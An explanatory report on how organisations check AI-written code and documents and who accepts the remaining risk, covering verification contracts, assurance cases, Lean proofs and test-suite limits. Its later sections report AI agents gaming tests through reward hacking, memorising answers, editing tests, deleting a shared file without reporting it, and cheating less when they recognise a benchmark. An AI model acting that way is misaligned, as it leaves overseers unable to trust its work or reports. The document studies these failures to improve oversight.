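# Human Accountability for Checking AI Output and Accepting the Remaining Risk

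## The people, the checks and the decision to release

When an organisation uses an AI model to write computer code, documents or analyses, the output usually passes through a pipeline, a sequence of checks and repairs that ends in release or use. Most research on these pipelines is about code, but accounting firms now put model-written tax papers and bookkeeping entries through similar steps. Traditionally, one person wrote the work and another read it before anyone relied on it. In a pipeline, a model writes the work, programs and other models do much of the checking, and the person who authorises release may see little more than a list of check results.

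People disagree about whether automated checks can also establish that the checking was adequate, and about whether only a person may accept the errors that remain.

### From request to release

Suppose a manager at an online payment service wants customers to pay only once, even if the connection drops and the app sends the payment a second time. Somebody turns the request into a specification, the written statement of what an output must do or contain. In software, the producing model is usually a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs as well as write text. The agent then writes the code and runs tests, small programs that feed the code a chosen input and compare the result with the expected answer. Some of the tests already existed, and the agent writes others. If a test fails, the agent changes the code and tries again, and this repair step can repeat many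 times. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes agents that run this loop and then declare the result ready for release.

The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code. A server runs the tests again, confirms that the program builds, and applies the team's style rules. If everything passes, a green check mark appears beside the change. A reviewing model, an AI model that checks another model's output, then lists objections and sends them back to the producing model for further repairs. Finally, a person with authority to release the change decides whether to sign off, which means recording their approval. Whoever signs off becomes the accountable person, who must explain the decision and bear its consequences.

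Products differ in who gives the final approval. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools with vendors' contract terms. GitHub bars its Copilot agent from approving or merging the pull requests it writes. If a project requires approvals, the person who gave the agent the task cannot supply one either. Cursor, a rival tool, lets customers have an agent approve low-risk changes by itself, up to a risk level they set in advance.

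### Three questions behind one green mark

People can easily take a green mark as the answer to three different questions. The first is whether the output is correct, meaning that it does what the specification and the person who asked for it require. The second is whether the checking was enough, given the stakes, to justify release, which is called verification sufficiency. The third is whether the organisation may accept the residual risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm that remain after every check and repair.

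The payment safeguard shows that code can be correct even when its tests are inadequate. Sion and April had a model build a payment service from a written specification. The service recognises repeated payments by a key sent with each request, and the specification tied that key to the user, not to the current login session. The model implemented this correctly in all five runs, but its own tests never checked it. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the key to the session, which could charge a customer twice after a fresh login, the model's tests passed the faulty version every time.

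The decision to release is separate from the results of the checks. If the version now in use is charging customers twice, a manager might release the new code at once, with the gap in the tests on record, because waiting would do more harm. A manager could also refuse to release code that passes every test, even if the tests meet all the company's standards. For example, the test system may run one copy of the service while the live system runs many. In a sample report, Sion and April list simultaneous retries across several copies as "not verified" for this reason, and a manager could decide not to risk customers' money on them. Careful checking can still pass a faulty output, since no set of tests tries every case. An error that gets through every check and into use is called an escaped defect.

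According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), the automated run confirms that the code is well formed, the program builds, the style rules hold and the existing tests pass. It does not confirm that the code does what anyone intended, or that the tests are sufficient, because it runs only the tests that someone has written.

People also find it hard to judge whether checking was sufficient. Dautovi and Wu (2026) argue in *VeeReview* that reviewers must weigh more than passing tests, because the evidence must also fit the requirement, the interfaces and the logic that changed. They had two people label 25 pull requests according to whether each kind of work came with a matching kind of check. The two raters' agreement was 0.154, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Their automated judge, built around a language model, was also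 inconsistent, changing its label in a quarter of the comparisons between identical runs. The sample is small, but the result gives little support to the idea that a reader can tell just by looking at a finished change whether it was checked enough.

Risk acceptance is the decision to release a system despite a stated residual risk. An executive may accept a risk based on a short description. An operator may later encounter the same risk as a puzzling system state, and an auditor may then have to work out whether the documented risk was the one the running system carried. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) therefore recommends tying every acceptance to the evidence and assumptions behind it to address this problem.

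### Doing the check, answering for it and paying for the harm

A test server, a reviewing model or a colleague can check AI output, but being accountable for its release requires more than doing the check. Farrag and Saber use the governance scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a board, client or regulator. The forum may question and judge the actor, who may face consequences. A reviewing model can produce an explanation on request, but it cannot face consequences such as losing a job or licence. Legal liability is a separate matter of who must pay compensation or face a penalty. It depends on contracts, statutes and courts, and it can fall on a company whose employee signed in good faith.

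A RACI matrix is a management tool that distinguishes who is responsible for carrying out each task from who is accountable for the result. It also lists whom to consult and whom to inform. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends drawing one up when setting an AI project's objectives.

A company can remain accountable for AI output without having people check every item. Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* reports that at KPMG and RSM, each professional is accountable for whatever the AI tools produce on his or her behalf, and a person reviews the work before it goes to a client. Botkeeper, which sells bookkeeping automation, also began by having staff review every recommendation its model made. Later they reviewed only those below 99% confidence, and eventually they stopped reviewing individual recommendations, though the magazine reports that the company remained accountable.

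Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that people should answer only for what they can control, and that control requires authority to stop the release, access to the evidence, working tools and enough time. An engineer who signs the approval without these will take the blame for harm they could not have prevented. Jarmak bases the argument on theories of responsibility and concedes that research on software organisations is limited.

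Contracts can separate the roles further. Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating every suggestion and for bearing the risks of using it, but Cursor's approval feature performs that evaluation and records the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber see no contradiction on an ordinary reading of the contract, since a customer can delegate a task and stay responsible for it. They object that the record shows that an approval took place but not what the approver, human or machine, assessed. That could matter in court. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses a team that does not read its code and points out that existing legal frameworks assume a person examined the work at some stage.

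### More output than people can read

All this matters more because people can't read everything. Jarmak cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, and adds that the number doesn't measure how closely anyone reviews them. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures the work of software teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took 441.5% longer, and changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. These are a vendor's numbers, and other things about the teams may have changed at the same time.

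Review practice varies more in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61% received no review. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, and people alone reviewed 10%. The unreviewed share depends a good deal on which projects are counted. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human ones.

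The trend may even have reversed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged changes and found that the share of agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. So teams can restore human review. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, and a log entry does not show whether that developer read the change. In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, engineers repeatedly complain that reviewers start to skim as the load grows.

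The other pressure comes from the tests, because the model that writes the code often writes its tests too. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Where developers and agents had worked together, 60.1% of the changes also touched test code. Within a given project, and for changes of equal size, the odds of touching test code were 1.65 times those for changes with no visible trace of an agent. These figures don't show whether the developer or the agent wrote a given test. In the projects they could build, Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how much of the changed code the tests exercised. The worry is therefore more that the tests come from the same source as the code than that they are sloppy. If an agent misreads the specification, its tests can repeat the mistake in its code and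 still pass.

One response is that automated checks can replace human reading altogether. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, writes for a team at the software company StrongDM that already forbids people to review its code. The opposing position is that a named person must judge the evidence and decide. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) reserves decisions about residual risk for an identifiable human or institution. The two positions partly overlap, since Sion and April want a human to make the release decision but agree that line-by-line reading cannot keep pace. They would have that person study evidence about the code instead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also leaves people to decide what the system should do, because checking against a specification cannot settle that.

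### The summary pipeline

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses a model to summarise 10,000 documents a month for the staff who decide claims. Of these summaries, 500 (5%) are defective, meaning they contradict the document or omit something the specification requires. Two reviewing models check every summary, and each catches 80% of the defective ones. Any summary that either model flags goes back for repair, and the rest go forward. A claims manager, who cannot read all 10,000 summaries, signs for the month's batch.

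The figures are deliberately round. A real manager would not know that 500 summaries were defective or that each reviewing model caught 80% of them, and would have to estimate both. The figures also don't show whether the two models miss the same summaries or different ones.

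## Deciding how much checking is enough

The claims manager who signs off on 10,000 summaries should write down the standard for the batch before the results come in. Anyone who sees the results first will be tempted to decide that whichever checks happened to run were the right ones. The model producing the work is another reason to set the standard early. Sion and April point out that once an agent may stop when its tests pass, the tests work as a reward, and far more programs pass a given set of tests than meet the specification behind it. They recommend that a person approve the standard before any code exists, so that the agent can't influence it afterwards.

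### Four gaps between intent and use

To work out what the standard has to cover, Sion and April distinguish the requirement R (what people actually need), the specification S, the program P, and the assumptions W about the world in which the program will run. Following the software researchers Zave and Jackson, they want the program to satisfy the specification (P ⊨ S), and the specification and assumptions together to guarantee the requirement (S ∧ W ⊨ R). Tests that come from the specification check only whether P ⊨ S.

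A requirement gap exists when S does not capture R. Suppose the specification requires the payment service to delete each payment's key after a day, but some customers' phones retry after two days. The code can follow the specification exactly and still charge those customers twice. A conformance gap, the more familiar failure, exists when the program does not do what the specification requires.

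The evaluation gap lies between the specification and the tests that the producing model can see. Sion and April define it as the share of programs that pass those visible tests minus the share that pass held-out tests, which are hidden from the model. If 95% of an agent's programs pass the visible tests and 80% pass the held-out ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. The model gap, where "model" means a picture of the environment rather than an AI model, lies between W and the live system. An example is the payment service's test system, which has a single copy of the service.

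Checking against the specification can close only the conformance gap, and tests rarely close it completely. To address the evaluation gap, Sion and April withhold the independent tests from the model that produces the output and show it only examples of inputs that fail. A pipeline can enforce that rule without human judgement.

Unlike the other gaps, the requirement and model gaps need someone who knows the customers or the live system. A test based on the specification can't reveal that the specified requirements are wrong, because it assumes they are right. Evidence about the model gap often arrives only after release, when an incident contradicts an assumption. The team should then add a new claim or an open question to the standard.

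### A contract before the code

Sion and April call their written standard a verification contract. For each requirement it lists guarantees, which are claims that evidence could show to be false, and the evidence that each guarantee needs. Their worked example is an online document store whose users may read only the documents they own. It has four guarantees:

- The service returns no document to anyone who has not logged in.
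- No request by one user returns another user's document, whether the request is direct or goes through a list, a search, later pages of results or an export.
- The service rejects an expired login token.
- The service never again returns a document that its owner has deleted.

The contract then requires three kinds of evidence. Property tests generate many sequences of requests and check that the rules hold throughout. Fuzzing sends the service many unusual document identifiers. For the third kind, the checker makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on them. The tests must fail on every mutant of the access checks. If a mutant is missing an access check and every test still passes, the tests are too weak. Mutants show most directly whether the checking was sufficient, because they reveal weaknesses in the tests, whereas property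 tests and fuzzing look for faults in the program.

The contract also leaves open whether an administrator may read all documents. The specification does not settle this, so somebody responsible for the service has to decide. Models can help find such questions. In the experiment by Sion and April, models that wrote tests from the specification noticed other ambiguities in it, but none identified this one.

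When the checks are finished, an assurance report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. It also states how strong the evidence is and what it did not cover. In the sample report, the ownership rule is verified, with no surviving mutants. The rule that a retried payment must never create a second transaction is violated, because a payment request timed out and was retried, leaving two transactions on record. Simultaneous retries across several copies are marked not verified. The report recommends blocking the release.

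Unlike a green mark, this separates what failed from what nobody checked, so a manager can act on it. Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because there is no empirical basis for adding up different kinds of evidence. A weakness of their sample is that the question about administrators appears in the contract but not in the report. A manager who reads only the report would see "verified" and never learn that the question is still open.

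The same format would suit the insurer's summaries. One guarantee might be that every amount and date in a summary also appears in the source document, which a program can check. Another might be that the summary mentions every exclusion in a policy, which a reader of some kind would have to check. A "not verified" entry might cover handwritten notes on scanned pages, if the test documents contained none.

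The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so it can be short even when the code is long, which appeals to people who have no time to read code. But the contract and report are so far a proposal that Sion and April drew up as an illustration, and their experiment produced neither. They say that someone still has to test whether such reports improve release decisions. They also consider deriving the guarantees from a specification without inventing requirements an unsolved problem, which matters if a model drafts the contract and a busy person approves it.

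### Matching the evidence to the stakes

For more than fifty years, engineers of dangerous systems have made written arguments about how much checking is enough. Their main tool is the assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The top claim might be that a hospital infusion pump is safe. Narrower claims support it, such as that the design prevents overdoses, and evidence such as test results and hazard analyses supports those claims. The organisation that builds the system prepares the case, and a certification authority decides whether to accept it.

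A good reviewer of an assurance case looks for defeaters, which are counter-arguments or facts that undermine a claim. For example, if the pump's test results all come from one flow rate, they give little support to a claim about every flow rate. Looking for defeaters is hard work when the case is long, and the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers who have to find the argument in so many pages may end up reviewing its presentation rather than the argument itself.

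Standards for critical software also match the amount of checking to the harm a failure could do. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, assigns software a level based on how severe a failure would be, from Level A, where it could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels call for more checking and for more of that checking to be independent of the developers. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification, also calls for more checking where a failure would do more harm, and it distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the system. Managerial independence means that the developers' managers do not direct the checkers, and financial independence means that those managers do not control the checkers' budget.

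Sion and April adapt these for agents. A technically independent verifier shares none of the producing agent's conversation, reasoning or tests. For managerial independence, the process that runs the producing agent must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace budgets with incentives, because a verifier rewarded for passing results has the same incentive as the producer to pass bad work. They also scale the evidence to the task. An access-control requirement might need tests that catch every mutant of every access check, while a few examples might be enough for a text-formatting tool.

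People still have to decide how high the stakes are. The code of a document store may look the same whether it holds recipes or medical records. A model that reads the surrounding contracts and policies could suggest how high they are, and might well be right, but the organisation still has to choose how much harm to risk in return for speed, and checking the output can't settle that. Once people have decided, a program can apply their decision to every release.

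### Can a model tell when checking is too thin?

If people decide how much evidence is enough, a model might still be able to judge whether the evidence meets that standard. A large test of this ability came from an audit OpenAI carried out for another purpose. The audit covered SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark developers use to measure how well models write code. Each task pairs a written request for a feature with a set of tests, and a model succeeds if its code passes the new tests without breaking anything that already worked. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI then examined whether the tasks themselves were sound.

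An automated filter checked the requests, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, agents investigated each task several times, exploring the project's code, running its tests and looking into why earlier attempts had failed. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

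The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The panels of engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Some tests required details that the request never mentioned, so they rejected correct code. Some requests left out things that the tests required, or were misleading. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete feature could pass. The two reviews differed most on this last problem. The engineers chose it as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (roughly 69 tasks), and the agent-assisted review chose it for 4.1% (roughly 30).

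That difference is the worst kind for someone who signs off releases. A developer will probably complain about a test that is too strict, because it holds up good code, but nobody hears about a defect that a weak test lets through until it does harm. The difference may have a simple cause, though OpenAI does not test this explanation. When a test is too strict, an agent can investigate the reasonable attempts that failed, whereas a weak test produces passes, which give the agent less to investigate.

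Neither percentage measures what models can do alone, because a researcher made the final call in the agent-assisted review. The percentages also don't measure how many bad tasks the filter missed, because both reviews covered only the 286 tasks it flagged and not the other 445. If the filter struggled with thin tests, as the agents seem to have, the benchmark contains more thin tests than either review found. The engineers could also be wrong, perhaps by calling tasks broken too quickly.

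Still, the engineers upheld 87% of the filter's flags, and OpenAI says finding such problems on this scale used to be costly or impractical. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. So models can find a lot of inadequate checking, and an organisation that doesn't use them for this is probably missing some. But a lack of flags is much weaker evidence that checking was adequate than a flag is that it was inadequate.

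Yu and colleagues tested a broader form of the same judgement by asking four models to review four published assurance cases, for systems including an infusion pump, a car's lane-keeping system and a messaging server. The models reviewed each case against four criteria: whether the links between claims and evidence are clear, the structure is sound, the wording is complete and unambiguous, and the argument stands up to criticism. With three prompt styles and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews.

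The models' average ratings were similar, mostly around 3 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), but the models barely agreed on individual cases. On a measure where 0 means chance agreement, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve values were below zero. Judging by the two raters in Dautovi and Wu's study of pull requests, people don't necessarily do much better.

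The infusion pump case included an unsupported claim that the design mitigates overdoses. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap and suggested suitable evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash also identified it, but wrongly flagged another claim with the same label, which did have support. All four models missed some unsupported claims elsewhere. Finding claims with no evidence should be among the easier parts of a review, since it doesn't require weighing any evidence.

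One of the researchers also graded every review by hand, again with 1 as the best score. When DeepSeek-R1 was given detailed instructions and a worked example, its criticisms of the arguments averaged 1.1 for quality of explanation but 3 for usefulness to the developer. A fluent review can therefore give a manager more confidence than it deserves. But the grades are one person's opinion, because no agreed list of the flaws existed, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable, so the study is better evidence of what to test for than of what models can do today.

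### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics provides the strongest case for letting a machine decide that checking is complete. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write a mathematical statement together with its proof. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every logical step. A proof covers every case, unlike a test suite, which tries only some. Once the kernel accepts a proof, the argument needs no further checking.

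Human readers can't offer that. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to repair. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem, about 13 million lines long, in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

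The agents' platform marked the theorem as proved, but it had checked each of the 29,511 component theorems separately, so the team rebuilt everything as a single project. That build fails if any proof contains a placeholder for a missing step, or if the theorem relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions it accepts without proof. An outside tool then confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in a short reference file and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself.

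The company Axiom Math carried out a larger project. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The code proves the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the work uncovered a problem in a published argument, which decades of expert reading had missed, and that they had to take another route around it.

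The checking software can have faults of its own, so it matters which parts a proof relies on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that made a nonsense proof appear valid, although the list of axioms the proof used revealed the problem.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it means. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician can do this in minutes, because the statement is one line long and the build also derives the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. It sorts the groups into three families (the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups and the groups of Lie type) and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Before trusting the result,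 somebody has to confirm that the Lean definitions of those families match the usual ones. If the definition of "Lie type" included too many groups, Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove.

Models can share this work. In the Fermat project, agents checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Lean would never have accepted a proof of that lemma, so the mistake could have wasted time but not produced a false result. But Lean can't catch a true statement that means something other than what was intended. The project's documentation warns that its versions of several famous theorems are restricted and should not be cited as the general results.

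Such mismatches turn up regularly in less famous work. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system that translates research papers into Lean, four experts compared the formal statements with the original papers. They found 21 discrepancies, all in work that Lean had accepted with no missing steps. An added assumption that the paper does not support counts as a discrepancy, even if the proof depends on it. The pipeline in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) addresses this with a rule that a faithful statement counts as progress even without a proof, and that the team must undo any proof of an unfaithful statement.

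A checker can even cause a pipeline to produce the wrong statement. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes did not match. The faulty step did not compile in Lean, so the system repaired it, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning, and Lean then checked a better proof than the one the student had written.

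*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can catch this drift in meaning. A formal statement passed the test only if it compiled and two reviewing models from different families agreed that it matched the original wording. In a random audit, the test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. It rarely accepted an unfaithful statement, and its mistakes were mostly rejections of faithful ones. For an agent that could use Lean while translating, the share of statements that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that passed the test, and human reviewers confirmed 23.8 of those points as real errors. The test was much less reliable for two other models. A follow-up review of 54 rejections for those models found real translation errors in only 4.

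This is better evidence for automated judgement than the study of assurance cases, and it comes from newer models. It also shows that such judgement depends on two things, which let Zhang and colleagues measure their test's reliability: people had judged a sample of the same statements, and each statement had an original text to compare it with.

A company that wants its software to meet the same standard has less existing work to rely on. Sion and April would accept a formal proof in place of tests where a guarantee is critical and the code allows it. A proof could establish that the payment service never charges twice for the same key, whatever the sequence of requests. But no public library contains the correct statement of what this company's customers should pay. Someone at the company has to decide that the key belongs to the user and not to the login session, and that two payments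 of the same amount a minute apart may both be genuine.

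## What passing tests do and do not show

Few companies will have a formal proof of their software, so most release decisions rely on tests. A test needs an input, such as two payment requests with the same key, and a judgement of what the right result is, in this case a single charge. Engineers call that judgement the oracle, and it is usually harder to supply than the input. For example, there is no single correct insurance summary to compare against, so a simple program can't judge whether a summary left out something important.

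A program that passes its tests has given the expected results for the inputs somebody chose. People then infer that it will behave well on other inputs, but that inference fails in three main ways.

### How a pass can mislead

The simplest failure is that the tests omit some behaviour. Under continuous human supervision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that translates programs in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The compiler passes a suite of more than 900 programs that engineers use to check professional compilers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that it handles valid programs well but also accepts invalid ones that a compiler should reject with an error, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. The suite checks only that correct programs produce correct output, so it gave the people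 supervising the work no reason to suspect a problem.

An agent that writes both the code and its tests can also build the same misreading of the specification into both. Suppose the specification requires the payment service to remember each key for one day. The agent takes this to mean a calendar day, deletes every key at midnight, and writes a test confirming that yesterday's keys are gone. The test passes, but a customer who pays at 23:59 and retries at 00:01 pays twice. The errors in the code and its tests are correlated, meaning that they occur in the same cases more often than chance would produce. Asking the same agent for another hundred tests might not help, because it would base them on the same misreading.

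The third failure is reward hacking, in which a model works to pass the tests instead of doing the task. It might edit a test, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

Sion and April looked for all three problems in an experiment where Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services five times each. All 15 programs passed every visible and hidden test. The model's own tests omitted some behaviour, but it had not misread the specifications or gamed the tests. So for a small job with a precise specification and a strong model, a manager should worry mostly about what the tests leave out, though larger jobs have gone worse.

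### The evaluation gap on large programs

Zhao and colleagues measured each program's evaluation gap, which is its visible pass rate minus its held-out pass rate. A program that passes all 50 visible tests and 70 of 100 held-out tests has a gap of 30 percentage points, but a manager who sees only the visible results sees a perfect score.

The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system's core (about 110,000). The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them as real users would, without requiring anything beyond the specification. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

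Nearly every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size is only a rough guide, though, because it explained about a fifth of the variation.

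Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test results reward hacking, which stretches the term. They found few deliberate exploits in the sample of programs they read. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database built this way passed 100% of its visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. That looks more like unfinished engineering than cheating, but the distinction matters little to whoever signs the release, because the test report looks the same either way.

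In one of the rare exploits, a supposed compiler had memorised the expected answers. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that scored 53% and 43%, but the search procedure dropped it because its visible score was lower. Many pipelines generate several candidates and keep whichever passes the most tests, so they can discard their best candidate in the same way.

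Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they added visible tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on tightly connected code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. Richer tests seem to help when an agent could already do the work but had no signal that it mattered.

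Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the strongest in the study, from around the start of 2026, are no longer the best available. The clean result for Sonnet 5.5 suggests progress, but its three services were far smaller than an operating system. Zhao and colleagues warn that held-out tests are a finite set, so a gap of zero doesn't prove a program correct.

### How often models cheat

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to separate cheating from honest failure. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written request, for example by demanding the answer 5 where the request implies 4, so that no honest program could pass. They told the models to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore meant that the model had broken its instructions.

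OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the impossible tasks drawn from real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong. On short programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9%. These rates are dated, but the experiments on lowering them are still useful. On puzzles with contradictory tests, replacing loose instructions with strict ones cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the larger projects, stricter instructions cut it only from 66% to 54%. Giving the model a way to stop and flag the task for a person cut the rate on those projects from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

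Any team can adopt that last remedy with little effort. An agent that can only succeed or keep trying has a reason to cheat when a test is wrong, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed that many tests are wrong.

For current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched the tracker in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports more rates from the same tests in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

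| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

So the choice of model matters a lot. Small differences in the table don't mean much, because each scenario variant ran only five times. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating here covers more than gaming tests. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and never reported it. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

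A low rate may be partly due to the model recognising that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a company can't assume that a published rate will apply to its own pipeline, where the model has no indication that its behaviour is being measured.

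The acceptance rule that agents are given may also affect whether they cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) told agents running on six leading models that work passing the visible tests is accepted, a rule many real pipelines use. In the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work, 33% cheated. Most agents that later saw a teammate's cheat marked "rejected" copied it anyway, so a team should probably keep rejected cheats out of any record its agents share.

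Evidence from everyday use is much more limited. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the tasks that went well, so there is no way to calculate from them how often agents do either.

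### What maintainers accept

A program can pass its tests without cheating and still not be what the people in charge of the project want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this gap in a March 2026 study. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects in which an automated grader runs tests on each patch, or proposed change. METR paid four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches addressed 95 problems in three projects; 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed.

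The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

METR used that figure to correct for noise. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Adjusted merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rates on average, and METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the difference is about 35 points.

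The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, but others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejections don't show that half the patches contained escaped defects. Style matters a lot in a project that volunteers must maintain for years, but a bank might not care about it in a one-off script. Failing the tests was better evidence than passing them. The 31 failed patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers thought the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems.

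The 68% acceptance rate means that maintainers rejected nearly a third of the real fixes that the same projects had once accepted, which is a problem for anyone who treats human review as the gold standard. The artificial setting may partly explain this, since the maintainers were reading old code and couldn't run the usual tests. They also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. The adjustment assumes that this noise affects AI and human patches equally, which may not be true.

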